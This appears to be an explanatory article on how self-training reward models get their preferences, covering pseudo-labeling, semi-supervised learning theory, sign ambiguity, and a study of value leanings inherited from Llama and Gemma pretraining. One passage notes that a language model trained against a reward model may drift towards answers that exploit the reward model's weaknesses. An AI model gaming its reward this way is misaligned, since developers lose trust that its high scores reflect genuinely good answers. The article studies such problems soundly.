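# Where the value signal comes from when a reward model teaches itself from unlabeled data

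## What does it mean for a reward model to teach itself?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to give higher-scoring ones. Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a person has marked the better answer. These comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, but a language model can generate any number of unmarked answers for almost no money. Researchers have therefore built reward models that mark some of the comparisons themselves and then train on the results. Such a model's rankings could come from the text used in its earliest training, the few human comparisons at the start, any written instructions, or the self-training itself.

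### Language models and preference pairs

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text get high probabilities. A model with no further training is called a base model. Given a question, a base model may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common in text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further, on demonstrations of good answers or on preferences, to act as an assistant.

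Demonstrations are of limited use for teaching qualities such as tone or harmlessness, because an annotator can't write a single correct example of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. This is the reason for using preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, with or without a label marking which is better. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on these methods, where the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and adds that it is basically just physics. The annotator picks the first. The label records the choice but not the reason, so a network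 could fit it by favouring either precise physics or formal wording.

The best-known use of such labels is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with "human values" in general. Labelers who had supplied no training data liked the new model about as much, which suggests that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals, though it is weak evidence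 about the wider public.

### From scores to probabilities

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with a small component that outputs a single number. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), that component starts as a random linear function of the language model's final internal representation. Before any training on preference labels, the scores are therefore arbitrary, but the model has already learned the features used to compute them during pretraining.

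Write r(a) for the score of answer a to some prompt, and r(b) for the score of answer b. The standard way to turn two scores into a probability is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a better than b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a large positive gap gives a value near 1, and a large negative gap gives a value near 0. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the probabilities for "a is better" and "b is better" always add up to 1. The formula comes from assuming that every answer has a positive strength p and beats a rival with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Setting p = e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r(a)) gives σ(r(a) − r(b)). Lambert calls this assumption about how people judge a useful approximation, "not a law of nature".

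When a label marks a as the better answer, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score. The loss is close to zero if a already leads by a wide margin, and it grows steadily as b's lead increases. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, illustrate this with two prompts. The answers to the first score 101 and 100, and the answers to the second score 1 and 0. In both cases the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the first answer is better, yet the losing answer to the first prompt outscores the winning answer to the second by 99 points. A reward model trained on pairs learns to order the answers to each prompt, but its raw scores are a poor guide to how good an answer is in absolute terms.

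That ordering is then used to train the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally maximise the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's distribution of answers has moved from where it began, multiplied by a number τ that sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits this drift but doesn't correct the reward model's ranking, so if the reward model prefers the worse of two answers, training still pushes the language model towards it.

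### One round of the loop

Self-training begins with seed labels, which are human labels on a modest set of preference pairs. Researchers train a first reward model on these pairs, then use it to score the answers in a much larger set of unlabeled pairs. The model's pseudo-label for each pair marks the higher-scoring answer as the better one, and the probability that the formula gives this label is its confidence. Researchers add the pairs that reach a preset confidence threshold to the training set alongside the seed labels, then retrain the model. The retrained model relabels the larger set to start the next round of this self-training loop.

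Suppose that the first reward model meets three unlabeled pairs, with reward gaps of 2.2, 0.4 and −1.6, and that the threshold is 0.8.

| Pair | r(a) − r(b) | P(a better than b) | Pseudo-label | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | a is better | 0.90 | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | a is better | 0.60 | no |
| 3 | −1.6 | 0.17 | b is better | 0.83 | yes |

The gap in the third pair is negative, so b has the higher score, with a confidence of 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. A confidence threshold of 0.8 keeps every pair whose scores differ by at least ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

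Retraining treats the two remaining pseudo-labels as if a person had supplied them. The loss on each falls as its gap widens, so training tends to push the gap of 2.2 higher and the gap of −1.6 lower. The strength of this push is 1 minus the confidence, or 0.10 for the first pair and 0.17 for the third, so among the pairs that pass, the less confident ones have more influence. The second pair is left out of training, but its scores come from the same weights, so they can change too. If its higher-scoring answer resembles the winner of the first pair, its gap may grow from 0.4 to above 1.39, and the pair would then enter the training set in the next round.

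Nobody has looked at any of the three pairs. If people would have preferred a in the third, the round has made the model more certain of a mistake. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which applies the loop to reward models that write out their reasoning, identifies the spread of such errors over successive rounds as a main challenge of self-training. A stricter threshold gives some protection, but it mostly keeps pairs that the model already ranks easily.

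### From handwritten digits to language models

Self-training is older than reward models. In *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) trace it to work from the 1990s and credit Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, with its first use in deep learning for images. Lee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, labeling each unlabeled image with the digit to which the network currently gave the highest probability and recomputing these labels at every weight update. With only 100 labeled images, the error on test images fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. With 3,000 it fell from 3.72% to 2.80%, a smaller gain, as expected when labels are less scarce. Lee gradually raised the weight of the pseudo-labels from zero rather than using a confidence threshold.

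*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to reward learning. Its tasks were simulated, such as a robot arm opening a window or a jointed figure walking. Each preference pair consisted of two short clips of behaviour, and a program replaced the human judge, preferring the clip that earned more of the task's true reward. The reward model pseudo-labeled more pairs from the agent's past behaviour and kept those with confidence above 0.99 or, on some tasks, 0.999. None of the three pairs in the example above would have passed, since 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6. On the window task, *SURF* matched an agent trained on the true reward with 400 queries to the program, while the method it built on needed 2,500.

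Some of that saving also came from cropping the clips at random. The researchers assumed that the better clip would stay better after cropping, which gave them more training examples for each label. The reward networks were tiny, with three layers of 256 units and no language pretraining, so they had little information about what made a movement better besides the program's answers and the researchers' assumption about cropping. A reward model built on a language model, by contrast, starts with features learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

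He, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended self-training to language models in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They set the threshold at 0.8 and argued that training on every pseudo-label would leave the model's performance unchanged. This is doubtful as a general rule, because Lee's network improved without a threshold.

Later systems differ mainly in how much human labeling they retain. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people first checked a core set of preference pairs. Language models then labeled many more, using the checked pairs as examples, and a reward model's own confidence helped to filter tens of millions of others. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human preference labels in training. Its reward model writes a critique and a verdict on each pair eight times. The average verdict is combined with the average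 of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds to produce the new pseudo-label. A pair is dropped only if the two averages cancel exactly, so this filter is looser than a confidence threshold. The average score of an eight-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for reinforcement learning on existing labels.

### A test for the value signal

Results like these show that self-training can raise a reward model's score on a benchmark, but they don't show what the model's preferences are based on. The value signal is whatever determines which answer in a pair is better when the unlabeled data do not. To look for it, researchers can change one input to the training process, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the final ranking of answers changes. If it does, that input supplies at least part of the value signal.

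The value signal could come from four inputs: the pretrained weights, the seed labels, the instructions, and the training loop. The pretrained weights carry a pretraining prior, the leanings that a network has from its training text, which researchers can test by starting from a different language model. They can also reverse or replace the seed labels. If the model has instructions, they can rewrite them. In constitutional AI, for example, the instructions are a written set of principles, called a constitution, that a model uses to judge answers. To isolate confirmation dynamics, the effects of training a model on its own judgments, researchers can stop after the first round of training and compare the outcome with that of a full run.

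Lee's digit experiments already include a test of this form. With 100 labels, adding pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%, and adding pretraining on the images cut it further to 10.49%. The two changes reduced the error by about the same amount, although the comparison is not perfectly clean because Lee also phased in the pseudo-labels later in the runs with pretraining. Digits have a correct answer, so the error rate was a sensible measure. For open-ended answers, the nearest substitute is agreement with golden labels, the benchmark labels that researchers treat as correct. These labels also record somebody's preferences, and a change in agreement with them is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two rankings.

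Xu and colleagues' system isolates the effect of the seed labels in a similar way. It learns each user's preferences from a handful of that user's comparisons, and all users share one pool of unlabeled answers. The same answer can receive a favourable pseudo-label for one person and an unfavourable one for another. The pool and the pretrained features are the same for both people, so the difference has to come from their own labels.

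Two training runs with identical inputs may disagree on some close pairs, because the scoring component's starting values and the order of the examples are random. A changed input therefore matters only if it flips more pairs than a rerun with the same inputs does. The effect of one input can also depend on the others, so a result holds for the settings tested. For example, rewriting the instructions has no effect on a network that can't process them, and the seed labels may matter less where the pretrained features already sort the answers well.

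The unlabeled pairs must also be held fixed, because somebody chose them. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. The researchers trained a small scoring component on top of a frozen model that handles images and text. Each training pair ranks a caption from the web above an altered copy, in which, for instance, a red fence becomes a blue one. They split the pairs by whether a separate image-matching network could detect the alteration, and trained one scorer on each group. The two scorers tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points on judging hallucination, meaning descriptions of things absent from the image.

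In another run, Li and colleagues paired human captions with model-written captions for the same images and trained the scorer to prefer the human ones. It scored 36% on the benchmark, which is below chance. They attribute this to the scorer learning every difference between the captions, including author, length and style as well as accuracy. In both experiments the pairs were already ranked, whereas in a self-training loop the model ranks them. But the people who run the loop still choose which prompts and whose answers go into the pool, and this determines which differences between answers the model can learn from.

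## Can unlabeled answers show which answer is better?

A pool of unlabeled answers shows which kinds of answer exist and how common each kind is, but it contains no judgments of their quality. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones, and there is a body of theory on how far the unlabeled ones can make up for missing labels. Broadly, unlabeled answers can help locate the boundary between two groups if those groups match the distinction people care about, but they can't show which group is better.

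### Two groups without names

The usual link between unlabeled data and labels is the cluster assumption. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) state in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that, under this assumption, points in the same cluster have the same label. A cluster is a region where examples lie close together. In *Improvability through Semi-Supervised Learning*, a survey of the theory, Mey and Loog (2019) explain that a strong version of the assumption lets a classifier approach the best possible one exponentially fast as the number of labels n grows, compared with the standard rate of 1/√n. They also warn that unlabeled data can make a classifier worse if the assumption is false.

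Suppose we describe each answer by a single number x, computed from a model's internal features. People would call half of the answers good, and the x values of these answers follow a bell curve centred at +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, and their x values follow a bell curve of the same width centred at −1. The best cut-off is 0, where the curves cross. Because the curves overlap, this cut-off sorts only 84% of the answers correctly.

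A learner that knows the data come from two equally common bell curves of this width can find the cut-off without any labels. The cut-off is the midpoint between the two centres, which is the average of the unlabeled points, 0. The variance of these points is 2, and each curve has a variance of 1. The remaining 1 is the squared distance from the midpoint to each centre, so the centres are at −1 and +1. But the unlabeled points would have exactly the same distribution if the good answers were centred at −1 and the bad ones at +1, so collecting more of them can't show which curve contains the good answers.

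With one seed label, the learner can guess which side of the cut-off is the good side. It takes a random answer that a person has labeled good and assumes that other answers on the same side are good too. The guess is right when the answer lies on the same side as the centre of its own curve, which happens 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, the learner swaps the two sides and sorts only 16% of answers correctly. With three labels and a majority vote, the chance of naming the sides correctly is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p = 0.84, or 93%. If the learner also gives more weight to labeled answers further from the cut-off at 0, the chance rises to 96%, because answers close to the cut-off are weaker evidence of which side is good.

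### The value of a label

Castelli and Cover (1996) analysed this situation in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*. Their learner knows the two curves but doesn't know which curve belongs to which class, or what share of the examples each class makes up. They proved that this learner needs labeled samples, and that labeled samples are exponentially more valuable to it than unlabeled ones. If only the shares are unknown, the advantage is smaller. It equals the ratio of the two kinds of sample's Fisher informations, which measure how precisely each kind lets the learner estimate the shares.

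In *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, Sinha and Belkin (2007) restate the first result as a formula. With l labeled and u unlabeled examples, and u much larger than l, the error above the best achievable level is roughly

O(1/u) + e^(−Dl)

The first term is the added error from not knowing the proportions exactly, and the second is the added error from possibly swapping the class names. D is larger when the curves overlap less. It is 1/2 for the two bell curves above, so each extra label multiplies the second term by about 0.61, and ten labels shrink it about 150-fold. Doubling the number of unlabeled examples only halves the first term.

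Knowing what share of the answers is good can sometimes replace the labels. If a developer knew that only 30% of answers were good, the smaller cluster would have to be the good one. This doesn't work with preference pairs, because every pair has one winner and one loser, so each group always makes up half of the answers.

Real data rarely follow two neat curves, so Sinha and Belkin studied what happens when the assumed curves are slightly wrong. The error still falls exponentially with the first few labels until it reaches a level set by the size of the mismatch. After that, the remaining excess error falls at a rate of about 1/√l, where l is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Beyond a certain number, more unlabeled examples don't reduce this excess error.

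Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) apply a version of the cluster assumption to reward scores in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. They assume that winning answers score higher on average than losing ones and that extreme scores are rare in both groups. They use a small set of labeled pairs to locate the two groups of scores. Their method then picks the cut-off with the lowest estimated error and treats each unlabeled answer above it as a winner. With 1% of the labels in a large preference dataset, the method beat strong methods that used 10%.

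They also prove that, under certain conditions, one cut-off will very probably separate all the labeled winners from all the labeled losers. For 100 pairs, 95% confidence and equal spreads, the two average scores must be about eight standard deviations apart, while those of the bell curves above are only two apart. The theorem therefore gives little support to pseudo-labels for answers that are hard to tell apart, although the practical method doesn't need perfect separation. A single cut-off also requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which training on pairs doesn't ensure. Xu and colleagues address this in their own system by centring each pair's scores on their average.

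### What remains without the assumption

Unless we assume a link between clusters and labels, the guaranteed benefit of unlabeled data can be very small. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) showed this for some simple tasks in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* In one, all examples up to an unknown point on a line belong to one class and all those beyond it to the other. The learner knows which class is on the left and has to find the point. Ben-David and colleagues gave the learner perfect knowledge of the unlabeled distribution, more than any finite pool could provide.

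This knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most about half. To get an error below 1% with 95% confidence, 300 labels are enough for a learner that ignores the unlabeled data, and about 184 are enough for one that uses them. The difference comes from where each learner places the cut-off between the two classes. The first puts it at the rightmost labeled example of the left-hand class, while the second puts it at the median of the unlabeled examples that lie between the two classes' nearest labeled examples.

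The proof stretches some parts of the line and squeezes others, which can turn any smooth distribution of points into an even spread. A cut-off on the original line is still a cut-off after the stretching. Peaks and valleys in the unlabeled data therefore don't change the number of labels needed in the worst case, unless the learner has some reason to think that the cut-off avoids the peaks.

Low-density separation, a common form of the cluster assumption, places the boundary between classes where examples are sparse. This can be wrong even when each class forms a clean cluster. Ben-David and colleagues give a counterexample with two bell curves like those above, so close together that their sum has a single peak, exactly at the best cut-off. A method that looks for a gap would therefore avoid the best cut-off. In another of their examples, where the curves have unequal widths, a cut-off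 at the sparsest point gives an error of 21%, while the best cut-off gives 17%.

Their proofs cover only cut-offs and unions of intervals on a line, and the benefit can be larger elsewhere. *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) considers examples with n yes/no features, where the label is the value of one of them. Knowing the unlabeled distribution can then reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of order log n. This benefit disappears if any rule could be the right one. Language models have many features, so the first case may be closer to theirs. But these results all concern how many labels a learner needs when labels are available, and none shows how to do without labels.

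### Reading first and judging afterwards

Whether unlabeled answers help also depends on whether the answers cause the labels or the labels cause the answers. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. They assume that the process turning a cause into an effect is independent of how the causes are distributed. In causal prediction, extra inputs then carry no information about the rule linking inputs to labels, so semi-supervised learning is pointless. In anticausal prediction, the inputs contain information about the labels that produced them, so extra inputs may help.

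Recognizing handwritten digits is an anticausal problem, meaning that the model predicts a cause from its effect. The intention to write a 7 produces the image, so images of sevens tend to resemble one another. This may be part of why pseudo-labels worked in Lee's digit experiments. A reward model has to predict an effect from its cause, because the rater reads two finished answers and then chooses between them. If the rater's standards are independent of how the answers were produced, the model can't learn those standards from more unlabeled answers, since two raters with opposite tastes could read the same ones.

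The evidence for the distinction is suggestive. Schölkopf and colleagues re-examined published results for self-training on 26 datasets. Self-training brought no significant improvement on the three datasets they classed as causal, but it helped on several of those where the label was a cause of the inputs or shared a cause with them. They describe their classification as subjective, and three causal datasets is a very small sample.

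Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) made a larger comparison across language tasks in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*. They counted a task as causal if people added the labels after reading the text, and as anticausal if, for example, a writer's own opinion of a product had shaped the review. Semi-supervised methods improved results by an average of 0.04 points across 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points across 50 anticausal ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so results improved considerably on some causal tasks and got worse on others. Jin and colleagues mention that selective publication may have exaggerated the difference.

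They also tested the idea with a simple cipher, adding random noise to whichever text they wanted to be the effect. On a standard measure of translation quality, unlabeled data improved causal prediction by 2 to 4 points and anticausal prediction by 38. The causal gain was above zero even in this dataset, which they had built themselves.

The independence assumption is doubtful for reward models. Raters learned their standards partly from the same writing that language models learn to imitate, so answers and judgments have common causes. The way developers build the pairs also matters. The altered image captions that Li and colleagues used are anticausal, because somebody decided which caption would be worse before it existed. Similarly, if a strong and a weak language model write the two answers, the text reflects the difference in quality before any rater sees it. Mey and Loog point out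 that even with full independence, unlabeled data can lower a classifier's overall error by showing which inputs are common, although they reveal nothing about the rule for labeling any particular input.

### A ranking and its reverse

The two bell curves left one thing undetermined, namely which side was good. A self-training reward model has the same problem, and the Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Suppose that a reward model r gives a probability p that a is better. Now replace r by −r, which gives every answer the negative of its old score. The reward gap changes sign, so p becomes 1 − p. The ranking of every pair reverses, but three quantities that a label-free objective might use stay the same:

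- Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Swapping the two doesn't change which number is larger.
- Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Swapping p and 1 − p only exchanges the two terms.
- A-over-B consistency compares the probability p that a beats b with the probability q that b beats a when the model sees the answers in the opposite order. The two should add up to 1, so the error is |p + q − 1|. After the reversal it is |(1 − p) + (1 − q) − 1| = |1 − p − q|, which is the same number.

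The three pairs from the worked example of self-training illustrate this:

| Pair | P(a better) under r | P(a better) under −r | Confidence under both | Entropy under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 keeps the first and third pairs under either model, with opposite pseudo-labels.

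Further training doesn't remove the ambiguity. Changing the sign of every weight in the final scoring layer turns r into −r. An objective built only from these three quantities keeps the same value, so its slope with respect to the scoring weights changes sign, while its slope with respect to all other weights stays the same. If two runs see the same data and start with weights that differ only in the signs of the scoring layer, they will therefore still differ only in those signs after every update. If the scoring layer's initial weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, both runs are equally likely. Averaged over many such starts, the trained model would agree with people on half of all pairs, however confident and consistent it became.

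The same ambiguity affects contrast-consistent search, which uses consistency alone to look for a true–false distinction inside a language model. A human label removes the ambiguity because the loss on a labeled pair depends on the sign. If a person marks answer a as better in the first pair, the loss is 0.11 under r and 2.31 under −r. One correct label is enough to favour r in this example, but as with the bell curves, a single label may come from an atypical pair.

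### Goals, planning and simplicity

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue against relying on a general principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to select the right orientation without labels. They consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out what the person wants. The observer explains the behaviour using two unknowns: a reward function R for the person's goals, and a planner p that turns goals into actions and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) equals the observed behaviour.

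Their first theorem is that any reward function can fit a person's behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, like coffee and reliably choose the wrong drink, or have no preference and order tea out of habit. More observations don't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows all of the person's behaviour.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't show which answer is better either. Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour as a planner p applied to a reward function R, and they measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). Its program needs only two extra minus signs,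 so the two explanations are about equally complex. This is the same sign symmetry as before, but in behaviour rather than reward gaps.

Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just carries out a fixed list of actions. A realistic explanation would also have to describe human biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it far from the simplest. Their formal results also depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, because an artificial one could give the right explanation a very short code.

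The observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or how sensibly they act. Observation alone can't supply these. Reward modeling already relies on one, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a labeler picks the answer with the higher score more often than not. If labelers reliably picked the answer they liked less, the same labels would support the opposite ranking. The assumption is hard to doubt for ordinary labelers, but it comes from the developers, not the labels.

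### Evaluations in the training text

These arguments are strongest against a learner that starts with no prior knowledge. A pretrained language model has already processed huge numbers of human evaluations, such as product reviews, teachers' comments and arguments about what somebody should have done. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves observe that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share normative assumptions. Much of what people write expresses these assumptions openly, and a model trained to predict that writing has to capture some of them.

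Taking written evaluations at face value is also an assumption, since people who write praise could in principle mean the opposite. But a reward model only needs to use the word "better" roughly as most writers do, and that doesn't require proving from first principles that the writers are sincere.

How much this helps depends on how the reward model expresses its judgment. If it answers in words, its training text has already taught it which answers are called "better". If developers add a new scoring layer, the layer's weights start out random, so high scores don't yet correspond to good answers, even if the model's features separate good answers from bad ones cleanly. The seed labels have to establish that correspondence. If the features do separate the answers cleanly, a few labels may be enough, because that is when the cluster assumption helps most.

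The reply also leaves open whose evaluations the model has absorbed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people from the same culture disagreed about the rational choice between gambles. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side, and even the order of survey questions can alter what people say they value. A large body of text contains all of these judgments. It provides much stronger grounds for ruling out a complete reversal of ordinary human values than for choosing between a blunt answer and a tactful one. That choice depends on the leanings that researchers can measure in each pretrained model.

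## What values does a reward model inherit from pretraining?

One way to measure these leanings is to give the same question to reward models built on different language models and compare how they rank the possible answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten open reward models that rank high on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Six are built on versions of Llama, Meta's family of open language models, and four on Google's Gemma 2.

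### Ranking one-word answers

Exhaustive token search, introduced in a 2025 study, scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a short question, then sorts the tokens by score. Because every token is scored, the top result is the model's highest-scoring one-token answer. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten models, the choice of underlying language model accounted for 27% of the variance in how their token rankings differed.

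A contrast between two words on one question could be due to chance, so in 2026 the team wrote 54 versions of the question with varied phrasing, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To keep the computation manageable, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. One dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed, which rules out the explanation that Llama-based models give agency words high scores whatever the question.

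The second dictionary, which covers five kinds of moral concern, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general bias toward certain words more than values.

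The agency and communion differences have a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both sets of ranks followed bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both families had, on average, more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

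The comparison of these ten models can't separate the effect of the choice of language model from the effects of size and training recipe. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion, and the models' developers used different training recipes.

### The same leaning before reward training

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues therefore computed the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal between best and worst. So did the base models (p < 0.001 in both cases).

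This second result is the best evidence in the study that the leaning comes from pretraining and not from instruction tuning. It doesn't identify the cause within pretraining, because Gemma and Llama differ in their training text, architecture and much else. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers have to change it. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which pretraining data about well-behaved AI systems cut a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%, though later training weakened the effect. *Helpfulness Hurts* also found that compassion towards animals, added by extra training on text between pretraining and instruction tuning, faded when the model was then trained to be helpful but survived training on code.

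### Writing the difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between Gemma and Llama as a reward function. The idea comes from the penalised objective that developers use to train a language model against a reward model. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training maximises

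Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sums run over all answers and the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) gives

r(y) = τ log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + τ log Z

Substituting this expression into the objective gives τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The ideal trained model is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r(y)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

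The formula for r(y) also gives a reward from any two language models: τ times the log-ratio of their probabilities is a reward that would turn the first into the second. The term τ log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two answers' rewards. (Christian and colleagues print a constant β where their convention implies 1/β, but a positive multiplier doesn't change the ranking.) This implicit reward exists even if neither model was trained from the other. It describes how Llama differs from Gemma, but doesn't measure what either values in absolute terms.

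In practice the raw log-ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two models give these probabilities to three possible answers:

| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | Average probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| a stray symbol | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | 11.51 | 0.0000006 |

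The stray symbol ranks highest for Llama relative to Gemma when tokens are scored by the log-ratio alone. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities, so that a token scores highly only if at least one model is reasonably likely to produce it. The weighted score is no longer the exact reward that would turn one model into the other, but it identifies the answers on which their behaviour differs most.

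To check the weighting, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared eight ways of scoring the change. The weighted score and one other measure tied for best at recovering the ten words. They preferred the weighted score because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

They then applied it to the "greatest thing ever" question. Among the 85,517 tokens they ranked for the small instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" had the highest score in Llama's favour. "Love" had the second-highest in Gemma's, behind a pair of asterisks used for bold text. They repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, which ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The gap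 generally grew with the size of either model. The 21 pairings are much weaker evidence than 21 independent tests would be, because they involve only ten models from two families and a single question.

### Same labels, different starting models

The cleanest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained themselves, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same preference data and settings for both, so only the starting model differed, as in the test proposed earlier for locating the value signal. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

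In the 77,000-pair run, the team saved each model every 1,000 updates and repeated the full token search. The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first save and narrowed over the first four. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model moved towards "families" and away from "decision". The rankings then settled, and the remaining 5,500 or so updates did not close the gap. By the first save, the models had already seen 16,000 labeled pairs, so the starting difference had persisted through that much training.

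More data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the data's source made little difference. Offsetting the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs in these experiments. Every run made two passes through its data, so larger datasets also meant more updates. But the 77,000-pair run plateaued early, which suggests that extra updates on the same pairs would not have been enough.

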